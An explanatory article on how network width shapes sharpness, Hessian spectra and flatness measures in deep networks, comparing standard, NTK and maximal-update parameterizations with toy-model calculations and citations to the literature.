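# How network width shapes the sharpness and loss landscape of deep networks

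## What are width, sharpness and a loss landscape?

The width of a neural network is the number of units in each of its hidden layers, the layers between input and output. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters over an image, width means the number of channels, one for each filter. The two main ways to make a network larger are to widen its layers and to add more of them. Practical networks are often very wide. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, describes a 28-layer image classifier whose second hidden layer has more than 50 times as many features as the input image.

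Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce an error called the loss. The loss landscape is the surface formed by treating the weights as coordinates and the loss as height. A wider network's landscape has more dimensions and a different shape. The curvature of the landscape limits how large a step training can take, and researchers have long suspected that it is also related to how well the trained network handles data it has not seen.

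### The network and its loss

A simple deep network receives an input x of D numbers, passes it through hidden layers of N units each, and returns a single number f(x). Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function. The weights between the input and the first hidden layer form an N × D matrix, the weights between two hidden layers form an N × N matrix, and the output layer has N weights. Doubling the width N therefore quadruples the number of weights between hidden layers. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) uses a small network of this kind, with two hidden layers of 200 units and ten outputs instead of one, to classify colour images of 3,072 numbers each. Even this network has about 656,000 weights.

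Write θ for the list of all P weights, and let the training data be pairs of an input xᵢ and a target yᵢ. The squared loss is

L(θ) = ½ Σᵢ rᵢ², where rᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ.

The error rᵢ on one example is called its residual. Classifiers more often use the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability, but the squared loss makes the algebra simpler.

The gradient ∇L is the list of P slopes, one for each weight. It points uphill, so gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights the other way, θ ← θ − η∇L, where the learning rate η sets the step length. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with a gradient estimated from a small random batch of examples. A minimum is a point with no lower point nearby, and the gradient there is zero. Large networks can often reach minima where L = 0, which means they fit every training example exactly.

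A network with one hidden unit, no nonlinearity and two weights, f(x) = abx, has a loss landscape simple enough to draw. For a single training example with x = 1 and target 1, the loss is ½(ab − 1)². Every point with ab = 1 is a minimum. These points form the floors of two curved valleys, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. There is a saddle between the valleys at a = b = 0. The gradient is also zero there, but the loss falls towards the valleys on two sides and rises on the other two.

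### Curvature and the limit on the learning rate

The Hessian H is the P × P matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. It measures how the slope changes from place to place. Because H is symmetric, it has P mutually perpendicular eigenvectors. Over a short distance along each eigenvector, the surface bends like a parabola whose curvature is the matching eigenvalue. A large positive eigenvalue means the surface bends steeply upwards, like the walls of a valley. An eigenvalue near zero means it barely bends, and a negative one means it bends downwards. The eigenvalues at the point a = b = 1 of the two-weight landscape are 2 (across the valley) and 0 (along its floor). The eigenvalues at the saddle are 1 and −1.

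Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. For the network with 656,000 weights, the full matrix would have more than 400 billion entries, so researchers compute the top few eigenvalues from products of the Hessian with vectors, without ever constructing it in full.

Sharpness matters for training because of a calculation on a single weight. Let the loss be ½λw², a parabola with curvature λ and its bottom at w = 0. The slope at w is λw, so one step of gradient descent gives

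w ← w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w.

Each step multiplies the weight's distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. The weight converges if that factor lies between −1 and 1, which for positive λ means η < 2/λ. It diverges if η > 2/λ.

Suppose λ = 20, so the limit is 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.05, which is 1/λ, a single step lands exactly on the bottom. At 0.09 the factor is −0.8. The weight jumps across the bottom at each step but lands closer to it, and after ten steps about a tenth of the original distance remains. At 0.11 the factor is −1.2, and after ten steps the weight is about six times as far from the bottom as it started and the loss is about 38 times as high.

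With many weights and a quadratic loss, the distance along each eigenvector evolves separately by the same rule. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with curvatures of 20 and 1. Gradient descent would converge along the direction of curvature 1 at any learning rate below 2, but at 0.11 it diverges along the other direction, and the run fails. A rate of 0.09 is safe but slow, leaving 39% of the distance along the direction of curvature 1 after ten steps. The largest curvature therefore limits the learning rate for every direction.

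The limit of 2/λ applies to plain gradient descent on the full training set. Cohen and colleagues derived the limits for two variants with momentum, in which each step carries over part of the previous one. With the usual momentum of 0.9, Polyak's version is stable for step sizes up to 3.8/λ and Nesterov's only up to about 1.36/λ. SGD has no such simple threshold in the sharpness. The curvature of a network's loss also changes as the weights move, because the loss is not a true quadratic. Under full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness often climbs to about 2/η and hovers there, a state known as the edge of stability.

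### Where the curvature comes from

For the squared loss, two differentiations split the Hessian into parts with different meanings. By the chain rule, the gradient is

∇L = Σᵢ rᵢ ∇f(xᵢ).

Both factors in each term depend on the weights, so the product rule gives

H = Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ + Σᵢ rᵢ ∇²f(xᵢ) = G + R.

This is the Gauss-Newton decomposition. The Gauss-Newton part, G, depends only on the output gradients, which measure how strongly each output responds to each weight. It has no negative eigenvalues because its curvature along any direction is a sum of squares. The residual part, R, contains the curvature of the network function itself, with each example's contribution multiplied by its residual. At a perfect fit, all the residuals are zero, so R = 0 and H = G. Near a perfect fit, R is small. *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) shows that if no ∇²f(xᵢ)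 has norm above a constant C, then the norm of H − G is at most C times the sum of the absolute residuals.

Many analyses and optimisers drop R, which can hide important curvature. In the two-weight network, the output gradient is (b, a), so G has eigenvalues a² + b² and 0, while R has eigenvalues ab − 1 and 1 − ab. At the minimum a = b = 1, R is zero and G has a top eigenvalue of 2. At the saddle, G is zero and all the curvature comes from R, so the loss would look flat if we used G alone. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) argues that R also matters in real networks, where it can fade late in training but carries significant information earlier.

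The output gradients also define a second, usually much smaller matrix. Stack them as the rows of a matrix K, so that G = KᵀK. Multiplying in the opposite order gives Θ = KKᵀ, which has one row and one column for each training example and the entries

Θᵢⱼ = ∇f(xᵢ) · ∇f(xⱼ).

This is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), introduced by Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. Each entry measures how much a step taken to correct the output on one example also moves the output on another. A gradient step changes the weights by −ηKᵀr, where r is the list of residuals, so a small step changes the outputs by about −ηΘr.

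G and Θ have the same nonzero eigenvalues. If KᵀKv = μv with μ not zero, multiplying both sides by K gives KKᵀ(Kv) = μ(Kv). Kv cannot be zero, since μv would then be zero, so μ is an eigenvalue of Θ. The same argument with Kᵀ shows that every nonzero eigenvalue of Θ is an eigenvalue of G. At a perfect fit, the sharpness therefore equals the largest eigenvalue of the NTK. This also explains the 2/λ limit in terms of the residuals. As long as Θ stays fixed, each step multiplies the residuals along an eigenvector of Θ by 1 − ημ, the same factor as for the single weight on its parabola.

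The shared eigenvalues limit how many directions can be curved. Cohen and colleagues trained their width-200 network on 5,000 images with ten outputs each, so K has 50,000 rows. If such a network fitted every target exactly, at most 50,000 of its roughly 656,000 eigenvalues could be nonzero, and the surface would be flat, to second order, in more than 600,000 directions. Widening the network adds weights but no examples, so the number of flat directions at a perfect fit grows with width, whatever happens to the sharpness.

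For cross-entropy, the sharpness matches the top eigenvalue of the NTK less closely. The Gauss-Newton part has an extra factor between Kᵀ and K, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs, and this factor shrinks as the classifier's predictions become more confident. The sharpness can therefore fall while the top eigenvalue of the NTK is still rising.

### What "wider" means

We can't determine how the sharpness changes as N grows until we specify how the other settings change with N. The rule that specifies this is called the parameterization. In *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024) define it as a rule that sets three quantities for each layer, each as a power of the width: the variance of the random initial weights, a fixed number that multiplies the layer's output, and the learning rate.

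Two parameterizations can give the same settings at one width but different settings at another. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) shows how to choose constants so that the standard parameterization (SP) and the maximal update parameterization (μP) describe the same network, trained in the same way, at a base width such as 128. At width 8,192 they describe different networks, so "the same network, but wider" is ambiguous unless the parameterization is specified.

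The table gives the three main choices for SGD, including the neural tangent parameterization (NTP), which Jacot and colleagues used. It shows only the dependence on N. In all three, the first-layer weights have no multiplier and their variance doesn't depend on width.

| | Initial variance, hidden and output weights | Hidden multiplier | Output multiplier | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP | 1/N | 1 | 1 | at most 1/N (squared loss) |
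| NTP | 1 | 1/√N | 1/√N | 1 |
| μP | 1 | 1/√N | 1/N | N |

A two-layer linear network with N hidden units is enough to see where the last column comes from. Let f(x) = m Σⱼ vⱼuⱼx, where m is the output multiplier, and train it on one example with x = 1. Its NTK is the single number

Θ = m²(Σⱼ uⱼ² + Σⱼ vⱼ²),

which is also the only nonzero eigenvalue of G. With the initial weights of SP, the first sum is about N and the second about 1, so Θ ≈ N + 1. In NTP both sums are about N and m² = 1/N, so Θ ≈ 2. In μP m² = 1/N², so Θ ≈ 2/N. Going from 100 hidden units to 10,000 thus makes this curvature about a hundred times larger, leaves it alone, or makes it a hundred times smaller. The learning rate that the curvature allows scales as 1/N, 1 and N respectively.

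*The Effect of Network Width on Stochastic Gradient Descent and Generalization* (2019) gave the 1/N limit on the learning rate in the SP row, which holds for the squared loss. But practitioners successfully train wide classifiers and language models in SP with much larger rates. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) traced this to the loss function. They proved that under cross-entropy, a rate that falls only as 1/√N keeps the loss, the gradients and the hidden layers stable, even though the raw outputs grow without bound as the network widens. Karkada notes that at a fixed rate, problems with SP may appear only once the network is wide enough, so a rate that is too large for the limit can go unnoticed in narrower networks.

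The μP row shows one of several equivalent ways to write μP. Yang and Hu (2020), who proposed μP in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, used a form in which the learning rate does not change with width. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) notes that this form and the one with a rate proportional to N give the same training dynamics. Vankadara, Haas and colleagues (2026), in *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts*, list a version with no multipliers, in which the output weights start with variance 1/N² and the learning rates of the input, hidden and output layers scale as N, 1 and 1/N. One can always move a factor from the multiplier into the initial weights and adjust the learning rate to match, and the network then computes the same function at every step. But its Hessian changes, because the weights are now in different units.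 A sharpness value is therefore hard to interpret without the learning rate. Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, account for this by multiplying the Hessian by the same width-dependent factor as the learning rate. In the linear example, μP's 2/N then becomes 2, the same value as in NTP.

Even so, NTP and μP train differently. In the linear example, one step changes the hidden weight uⱼ by −ηmvⱼr, which is of order 1/√N in NTP and of order 1 in μP. With 10,000 hidden units, the change is around one hundredth in NTP and as large as the weight itself in μP. Yang and Hu found the same scalings for the hidden units of nonlinear networks with one hidden layer.

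In lazy training, a term from *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018), the network behaves like its linear approximation around the initial weights, and its NTK barely changes. In feature learning, the hidden units' responses change substantially during training, and the NTK changes with them.

Once the parameterization is fixed, width may still have three kinds of effect, and evidence about one does not settle the others. It may change the loss surface, including the curvature at the starting point, the flatness of the minima and how those minima connect. It may also change the path of training, because gradient descent visits only a small part of the surface, where the curvature may be quite different from elsewhere. Finally, any of these changes may affect performance on new data, which the training loss does not measure.

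## Which measures of flatness can be compared between widths?

Whether a wider network counts as flatter depends on the measure of flatness and on the parameterization. The linear network from the previous section is simple enough to work out the differences exactly. Write it as

f(x) = s Σᵢ aᵢbᵢx,

with N hidden weights bᵢ, N output weights aᵢ and an output multiplier s. Train it on a single example, x = 1 with target y, under the loss ½(f − y)².

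### Sharpness at a typical minimum

At a perfect fit, the sharpness equals the network's single NTK value:

S = s² Σᵢ (aᵢ² + bᵢ²).

If the weights at the fit still have their typical initial size, the values from the previous section apply, and S is about N + 1 in SP (s = 1), 2 in NTP (s = 1/√N) and 2/N in μP (s = 1/N). Wider networks are therefore sharper in SP, flatter in μP and equally sharp in NTP. These values vary slightly because the initial weights are random. According to a variance formula from Noci and colleagues, S in NTP is 2, plus or minus about 0.2 at a width of 100 and about 0.02 at a width of 10,000.

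Training has to move the weights to reach the fit, so their size may change on the way. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps the quantity (Σaᵢ² + Σbᵢ²)² − 4(Σaᵢbᵢ)² constant in this model, which determines the sharpness at the end. For a target of 1 and a wide network, the final sharpness is about N in SP, 2 in NTP and 2.8/N in μP. Training raises the μP value by about 40%, but all three trends survive. (The flattest minimum of the model is a different point, with trends of its own.)

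Much of the disagreement comes from the units of the weights. Scaled sharpness, the sharpness multiplied by the learning rate's width factor, stays constant as width changes in SP, NTP and μP. It can therefore be compared between widths to judge whether a learning rate is stable.

### How random noise gets diluted

Another common test of flatness is to add random noise to the trained weights and see how much the loss rises. If every weight in the toy model receives independent noise with standard deviation σ, the expected rise at a perfect fit is exactly

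½σ²S + ½s²Nσ⁴.

In NTP this is σ² + ½σ⁴, which does not depend on N. Noise of 0.1 per weight raises the loss by about 0.01 whether the network has 100 hidden units or 10,000.

The result changes if we fix the total length ρ of the perturbation instead. There are 2N weights, so each receives noise with variance ρ²/2N, and the expected rise in loss in NTP is also about ρ²/2N. With ρ = 1, that is 0.005 at a width of 100 and 0.00005 at 10,000. The wider network looks a hundred times flatter, although its sharpness is still 2, because the standard deviation of the noise on each weight has dropped from about 0.07 to 0.007. In SP, the same test gives about ρ²/4 at every width, even though the sharpness grows in proportion to N.

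This dilution also occurs in real networks. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, trained pairs of image classifiers at several widths and measured the distance between the two networks in each pair. They then moved one network by that distance in a random direction. This lowered accuracy in narrow networks, but the drop became negligible after a modest increase in width. They attribute the smaller drop to the noise being spread over more weights, since weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights, kept the distance from growing much with width. In support, they found that the noise changed the hidden layers' activations less as the networks widened.

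The same experiments show that a random direction can be very unrepresentative. The second trained network was exactly as far from the first as the randomly perturbed one was, but Ito and colleagues found a qualitatively different pattern when they compared its hidden activations with those of the first. In the toy model under NTP, a step of length ρ along the gradient of the output raises the loss by about ρ², which is 2N times the average rise for a random step of the same length.

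Searching for the worst direction avoids this dilution, but with one fixed radius for the whole network, the result can become a measure of a single layer as width grows. In SP, the output is far more sensitive to the output weights than to the hidden weights, so the worst perturbation puts a fraction N/(N + 1) of its squared length on the output layer, which is 99% at a width of 100. *μP²* (Haas, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect in sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that lowers the loss at the worst point within a fixed radius of the current weights. In wide networks, standard SAM effectively perturbs only the last layer.

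### The same function can be flat or sharp

Even when the noise or the radius is fixed, a deeper problem remains, because many settings of the weights can give the same function. A ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) uses this symmetry to argue against most definitions of flatness.

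In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights of one layer by a positive number α and dividing those of the next layer by α leaves the network's function, and therefore its test error, unchanged. But the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the first layer's weights are divided by α², and those for the next layer are multiplied by α². Choosing α small or large enough can therefore turn any minimum with a nonzero Hessian into an equivalent one whose sharpness exceeds any chosen value.

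The two-weight network f(x) = abx has the same symmetry. The settings (a, b) = (1, 1) and (3, 1/3) both compute f(x) = x, but the sharpness a² + b² is 2 at the first and about 9.1 at the second.

Rescaling can even change how sharpness grows with width. In SP, the toy model with 10,000 hidden units has a sharpness of about 10,001. Dividing every hidden weight by 10 and multiplying every output weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged but reduces the sharpness to about 200. If the rescaling is chosen to minimise sharpness at each width, sharpness grows as 2√N instead of N. The growth of sharpness with width therefore depends partly on where initialisation and training place the weights, and two families of networks that compute identical functions can show different growth.

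In deeper networks, rescaling can sharpen many directions at once. Dinh and colleagues prove that if the Hessian at a minimum has r nonzero eigenvalues, some equivalent network has at least r minus n eigenvalues above any chosen value, where n is the number of weights in the smallest layer. A ReLU network the size of the previous section's width-200 classifier has at most 50,000 nonzero eigenvalues at a perfect fit, and its smallest layer has 2,000 weights. The theorem therefore guarantees that rescaling can make up to 48,000 of them arbitrarily large. Each added hidden unit adds ten output weights, so at a width of 5,000 the smallest layer has 50,000 weights and the theorem no longer guarantees any large eigenvalues. The separate result for the largest eigenvalue holds at every width.

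Flatness defined by volume fails in the opposite way. In 1997, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber described a flat minimum as a large connected region where the error stays roughly constant. Dinh and colleagues proved that for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, this region has infinite volume around every minimum at which neither layer is entirely zero. All such minima are equally flat by this measure, so it can't be used to compare widths.

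Ordinary training can change the scale of the weights enough to make comparisons of sharpness misleading. In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2018) trained a nine-layer image classifier once with batches of 128 images and once with batches of 8,192. The small-batch solution looked flatter than the large-batch one without weight decay and sharper with it, although it had the lower test error both times. The network used batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs to a standard size, so the size of the weights had little effect on the function it computed. Solutions with smaller weights looked sharper because a perturbation of fixed length was larger relative to those weights.

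### Measures that allow for rescaling

Li and colleagues used filter normalisation to account for differences in weight scale between networks. They drew a random direction in weight space, then rescaled the part belonging to each filter (the incoming weights of one unit or channel) to the same length as the filter. A network with large weights therefore receives proportionally large perturbations. They plotted the loss along two such directions for 56-layer image classifiers with one, two, four and eight times the usual number of channels. The wider networks had visibly flatter minima, and the loss surface around those minima was smoother.

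Filter normalisation removes the effect of scale but not all of the dilution. In a layer with N inputs, adding a random vector as long as the filter changes the unit's weighted sum by only about 1/√N of the largest change a vector of that length could make. A trained filter can be much better aligned with its inputs. If that alignment persists as the network widens, the effect of the noise shrinks relative to the trained signal. The dilution that Ito and colleagues later described may therefore explain part of the flattening in these plots.

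Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, made the correction into a general definition. Their adaptive sharpness is the largest rise in loss over perturbations ε that satisfy

‖T⁻¹ε‖ₚ ≤ ρ,

where T is a diagonal matrix that holds the absolute value of each weight. Each weight can then move in proportion to its own size. When rescaling multiplies a weight by 3, its allowed range also triples, so the set of reachable functions stays the same. For small ρ and p = 2, the curvature that matters in the two-weight network is 2a²b², which equals 2 at both (1, 1) and (3, 1/3). Kwon and colleagues show that the proof also works when T uses the norms of whole filters, as in filter normalisation. It does not work with one norm for a whole layer, because rescaling can act on individual units.

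Invariance to rescaling is still not enough to make a measure comparable between widths. In the toy model, hidden unit i contributes cᵢ = saᵢbᵢ to the output, and the adaptive curvature with p = 2 is 2Σcᵢ². In SP and NTP, the contributions start at around 1/√N with mixed signs, so the adaptive curvature is about 2 at any width. The two parameterizations agree because in this model they describe the same functions in different units. In μP, each contribution is around 1/N, and the adaptive curvature falls as 1/N. Here the network really is less sensitive to relative errors, because errors in many small contributions average out.

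The trend with width also depends on the norm in the definition. With p = ∞, every weight can change by up to the same percentage, and the changes can all push the output in the same direction. The worst-case rise is then about 2ρ²(Σ|cᵢ|)², which grows in proportion to N in SP and NTP and is constant in μP. The table lists the trends at a typical fit.

| Measure in the toy model | SP | NTP | μP |
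|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | grows as N | constant | falls as 1/N |
| Scaled sharpness | constant | constant | constant |
| Average rise, equal noise on every weight | grows as N | constant | falls as 1/N |
| Average rise, noise of fixed total length | constant | falls as 1/N | falls as 1/N² |
| Adaptive sharpness, p = 2 | constant | constant | falls as 1/N |
| Adaptive sharpness, p = ∞ | grows as N | grows as N | constant |

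Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) mainly used the p = ∞ version in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. They chose not to compare networks of different widths because changing the width changes the loss surface itself, while the geometric argument for flatness concerns points on one surface.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also point out that adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of the network's outputs. Once a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying all its outputs by a constant above 1 makes it more confident and lowers the cross-entropy loss, and both the loss and the adaptive sharpness can shrink towards zero. In SP, a classifier's raw outputs can grow with N at the learning rates people use, so a wider network could look flatter just because its outputs are larger. To correct for scale, Andriushchenko and colleagues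 follow earlier work and divide the outputs for each example by their standard deviation across the classes before computing the sharpness.

Fisher-based measures replace distance between weights with distance between predictions. The Fisher information matrix F describes how quickly the predictions change as the weights move. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) describes Fisher SAM, a variant of SAM that uses F to scale its perturbations. For the squared loss with unit noise, F equals the Gauss-Newton matrix G, so at a perfect fit it also equals the Hessian. If we allow every perturbation with εᵀFε ≤ ρ², the largest rise in loss is about ½ρ² at every such minimum and every width. Because this value is always the same, it can't show whether width affects flatness.

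A related quantity, the Fisher–Rao norm θᵀFθ, equals 4y² in the toy model, again whatever the width or parameterization, because it depends only on the output. Keeping only the diagonal of F, a common shortcut in large networks, makes the largest rise in loss depend on width again. In the toy model, this rise becomes Nρ² in all three parameterizations because a wider network has more weights to perturb.

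### What the top eigenvalue, the trace and larger perturbations measure

The trace of the Hessian, the sum of all its eigenvalues, is another common measure of flatness. In the toy model with one example it equals the sharpness at a perfect fit, but in general the two can behave differently as a network widens. Noci and colleagues study a version with D inputs and D training examples, each with a single nonzero entry, and an extra factor of 1/√D on the output. Under NTP, with weights of typical initial size, the trace at a perfect fit is about 2 at every width. By a standard result on random matrices, the top eigenvalue is about

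(1/D)[1 + (1 + √(D/N))²]

when D and N are both large. This falls from 5/D at N = D towards 2/D in very wide networks. Widening therefore flattens the sharpest direction while the total curvature stays the same.

The top eigenvalue determines whether a given learning rate is stable, provided that both are scaled by the same width factor. It also determines the largest rise in loss that a small perturbation of fixed length can cause. The trace measures how much the loss rises on average when every weight receives the same small amount of noise, for example because a computer stores the weights with fewer digits. Andriushchenko and colleagues derive the same correspondence for adaptive sharpness, linking the worst-case rise to the top eigenvalue and the average rise to the trace. The worst-case rise measures curvature only near a minimum, because elsewhere the slope dominates it.

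Calculating the Hessian's trace exactly usually takes too much computation in a large network, so researchers estimate it from products of the Hessian with random vectors. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) instead derives a symbolic formula for the trace in convolutional networks and uses the trace to build a measure called relative flatness.

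Eigenvalues and traces describe the loss only near the minimum. In the toy model under NTP, the trace predicts a rise in loss of σ² when each weight receives noise of size σ. This is accurate to within half a percent at σ = 0.1, but at σ = 1 the true rise is 1.5 instead of 1. A finite perturbation measures how far the weights can move before the loss becomes high, but one must choose how its size changes with width. Kwon and colleagues' generalisation bound for adaptive sharpness contains one such choice. For k weights with noise of size σ on each, its radius ρ grows roughly as √k σ, which holds the noise per weight fixed.

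The original bound behind SAM, which *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) restates, caps the loss on new data at the worst training loss within the radius plus a term that grows with the number of weights. A wider network has more weights, so lower sharpness does not by itself give it a lower bound.

The size of the perturbation can matter more than the choice between trace and top eigenvalue. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the adaptive forms of both measures with versions that use larger perturbations, with relative noise of 50%. Among pairs of trained networks in which one had both lower sharpness and smaller weights, they counted how often that network generalised worse. For a 13-layer image classifier without batch normalisation, this happened in 61% of pairs with the trace and 59% with the top eigenvalue, compared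 with 3.0% and 5.6% with the larger perturbations. These networks shared one architecture and differed in training settings, so the figures do not show that the larger perturbations rank networks of different widths correctly.

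## What shape does the loss surface have before training as width grows?

At a random starting point, the loss surface of a wide network is almost flat in nearly every direction and very steep in a few. *Singularity of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016) reported this pattern both before and after training. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (Sagun, Evci and colleagues, 2017) then computed all the eigenvalues of the Hessian, known as its spectrum, for a network with two hidden layers and about 5,000 weights. Most of the eigenvalues lay in a "bulk" close to zero, and a few outliers were much larger.

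These networks were tiny. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) pointed out that practical image classifiers have tens of millions of weights or more, and that it was unclear whether the pattern would persist at that size. Later studies found the pattern in a wide range of architectures and datasets, as Arjevani (2026) recounts in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*.

When a network has more weights than output values to fit, the Gauss-Newton part G must have flat directions, and these make up part of the bulk. Sagun and colleagues used this counting argument to explain the bulk, but Arjevani objects that the bulk persists when training examples far outnumber weights. In that case the argument no longer guarantees any flat directions, so the explanation has to come from the size of the eigenvalues.

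### A growing maximum and a shrinking average

Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019), in *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*, calculated these sizes for the Fisher information matrix,

F = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ ∇fₖ(xᵢ)∇fₖ(xᵢ)ᵀ,

where i runs over the n training examples and k over the network's C outputs. For the squared loss, this is G divided by n, because Karakida and colleagues average the loss over the examples instead of summing it. F does not depend on the targets, so we can study it before training without knowing how badly the network fits the data.

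The calculation covers deep networks in SP with random weights and inputs of independent Gaussian noise. As the width N increases, the average eigenvalue of F falls as 1/N, while the largest grows in proportion to N.

Both trends follow from the NTK, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as G. Take a network with a single output. When N is large, each diagonal entry of the NTK (the squared length of one example's output gradient) is close to pN. Each of the other entries (the overlap between the gradients of two examples) is close to qN. The numbers p and q depend on the depth, the nonlinearity and the initial variances, but not on the width. A matrix with this pattern has one eigenvalue of [p + (n − 1)q]N and n − 1 eigenvalues of (p − q)N. Dividing by n gives the largest eigenvalue of F,

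λ ≈ [p + (n − 1)q]N / n,

which approaches qN when there are many examples. The average falls because the eigenvalues of F add up to pN, while the number of weights grows as N².

For a ReLU network with 1,000 input units, two hidden layers of 1,000 units, one output and no biases, with every weight initialized with variance 2/1,000, the formulas give p = 3 and q ≈ 0.69. For 100 random inputs, F has one eigenvalue of about 709 and 99 more that average 23. The other two million are zero, so the overall average is 0.0015.

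More data would make more of these eigenvalues nonzero, but few could be large. None is negative and they sum to about 3,000, so at most 3,000 of the two million can exceed 1, however many examples there are. This answers Arjevani's objection for the Gauss-Newton part. For the full Hessian, Arjevani uses a symmetry argument. In a ReLU network with two hidden layers, the Hessian averaged over random starting weights has one small positive eigenvalue that repeats about N² times, so at a single random start, the share of eigenvalues near zero approaches 100% as the network widens.

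### The learning rate this curvature allows

The largest eigenvalue, λ, grows with N, so the upper limit on the learning rate, 2/λ, falls as 1/N. In the example, the limit is about 0.0028, and making every layer, including the input, ten times as wide reduces it to about 0.00028.

Karakida and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks with three hidden layers at many combinations of width and learning rate. On artificial data, runs with learning rates above the predicted limit diverged. Some runs below it diverged too, but the range of learning rates where this happened shrank as the networks widened. The formula also gave good estimates for SGD on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Strictly, it applies only if training ends at a minimum whose weights look like a fresh random draw, which real training does not guarantee. Karakida and colleagues suggest it works anyway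 because very wide networks move little from where they start.

For cross-entropy, the initial curvature is a less reliable guide because the curvature changes during training, so no fixed limit can be calculated in advance. In *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants* (2019), Karakida and colleagues prove that the C largest eigenvalues of the corresponding Fisher matrix also grow in proportion to N. But when they trained a classifier of width 2,000, the largest eigenvalue fell towards zero as the predictions approached the correct labels.

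### Why the maximum stays constant in NTP

In NTP the largest eigenvalue, like the toy model's sharpness, does not grow with N. Karakida and colleagues show that NTP's different scaling of the weights divides the eigenvalues of F by a factor proportional to N. This factor is 1,000/2 in the ReLU example, so the largest eigenvalue falls from 709 to about 1.4, and it stays there at every width. If we sum the loss over the examples instead of averaging it, the largest eigenvalue grows with the number of examples.

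The surface is just as uneven in the new units. In both SP and NTP, the largest eigenvalue in the example is about 470,000 times the average, and this ratio grows as N². The maximum therefore grows in SP only because of the choice of units, but in both parameterizations a few directions become steeper relative to all the others as width grows.

### How to remove the large eigenvalues

With many examples, the largest eigenvalue comes almost entirely from q, the overlap between gradients at different inputs. q is zero in networks that Karakida and colleagues call centred, which have no biases and use a nonlinearity, such as tanh, that averages to zero over Gaussian inputs. In these networks, two unrelated inputs produce unrelated signals in every layer, and their gradients are nearly perpendicular. ReLU units never have negative outputs, so even unrelated inputs produce overlapping signals.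 Biases have a similar effect because they add the same signal for every input.

Setting q = 0 in the formula leaves pN/n, which stops growing if the number of examples increases in proportion to the width. The toy model is centred, but its sharpness in SP still grows as N + 1 because it has only one example. For q to be zero, the inputs must also be unrelated on average. Images with only positive pixel values overlap at the input, which makes q positive even in a centred network.

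*The Normalization Method for Alleviating Pathological Sharpness in Wide Neural Networks* (Karakida et al., 2019) describes a remedy for networks that are not centred. It shows that the steepest directions are the average gradients of the C outputs. A step along one of these gradients shifts the corresponding output the same way for nearly every example. Subtracting each output's average over the training set cancels this shared shift and removes the large eigenvalue. In the ReLU example, this would eliminate the eigenvalue of 709 and leave the 99 that average 23.

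If the number of examples is fixed, the remaining eigenvalues still grow with N. If the number of examples grows in proportion to N, the theory only shows that the largest remaining eigenvalue lies between a constant and a multiple of √N. In experiments with as many examples as hidden units per layer, that eigenvalue stayed roughly constant. Karakida and colleagues also trained ReLU networks with and without the subtraction. The largest usable learning rate fell with width in the networks without it, but the subtraction allowed larger rates and made the limit independent of width.

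Batch normalisation includes this subtraction, but the subtraction helps only in the last layer. If a ReLU network normalises just its hidden layers, the largest eigenvalue still grows in proportion to N, because the last hidden layer's outputs still overlap between examples. Layer normalisation doesn't remove the growth either, because it subtracts an average over the units of a layer separately for each example, so the shift that the examples share remains.

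### What sets the outliers

Sagun and colleagues concluded that adding parameters only scales the bulk of the eigenvalues, while the data determine the outliers. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 30 units to classify points from 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 Gaussian clusters, with one class per cluster. The number of outliers matched the number of classes in every case. When they enlarged the network and kept the data fixed, they found no change in the density of large eigenvalues.

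The second result seems to conflict with a maximum that grows as N in SP, but Sagun and colleagues measured these networks after training, while Karakida and colleagues' result is for random weights. Training with a fixed learning rate tends to avoid regions too sharp for that rate, which may have hidden the effect of size.

Each new class in the cluster experiment added both a cluster of data and an output unit, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Karakida and colleagues' theory predicts C large eigenvalues, one per output, even when the inputs are noise with no clusters. So at initialisation, the number of outputs is enough to explain the number of outliers. In deep linear networks, *Depth, Not Data* (2026) attributes the gap in the spectrum of G to the number of layers. When the singular values of the weight matrices are nearly equal, the ratio of the dominant eigenvalues to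 the other nonzero ones is roughly the depth.

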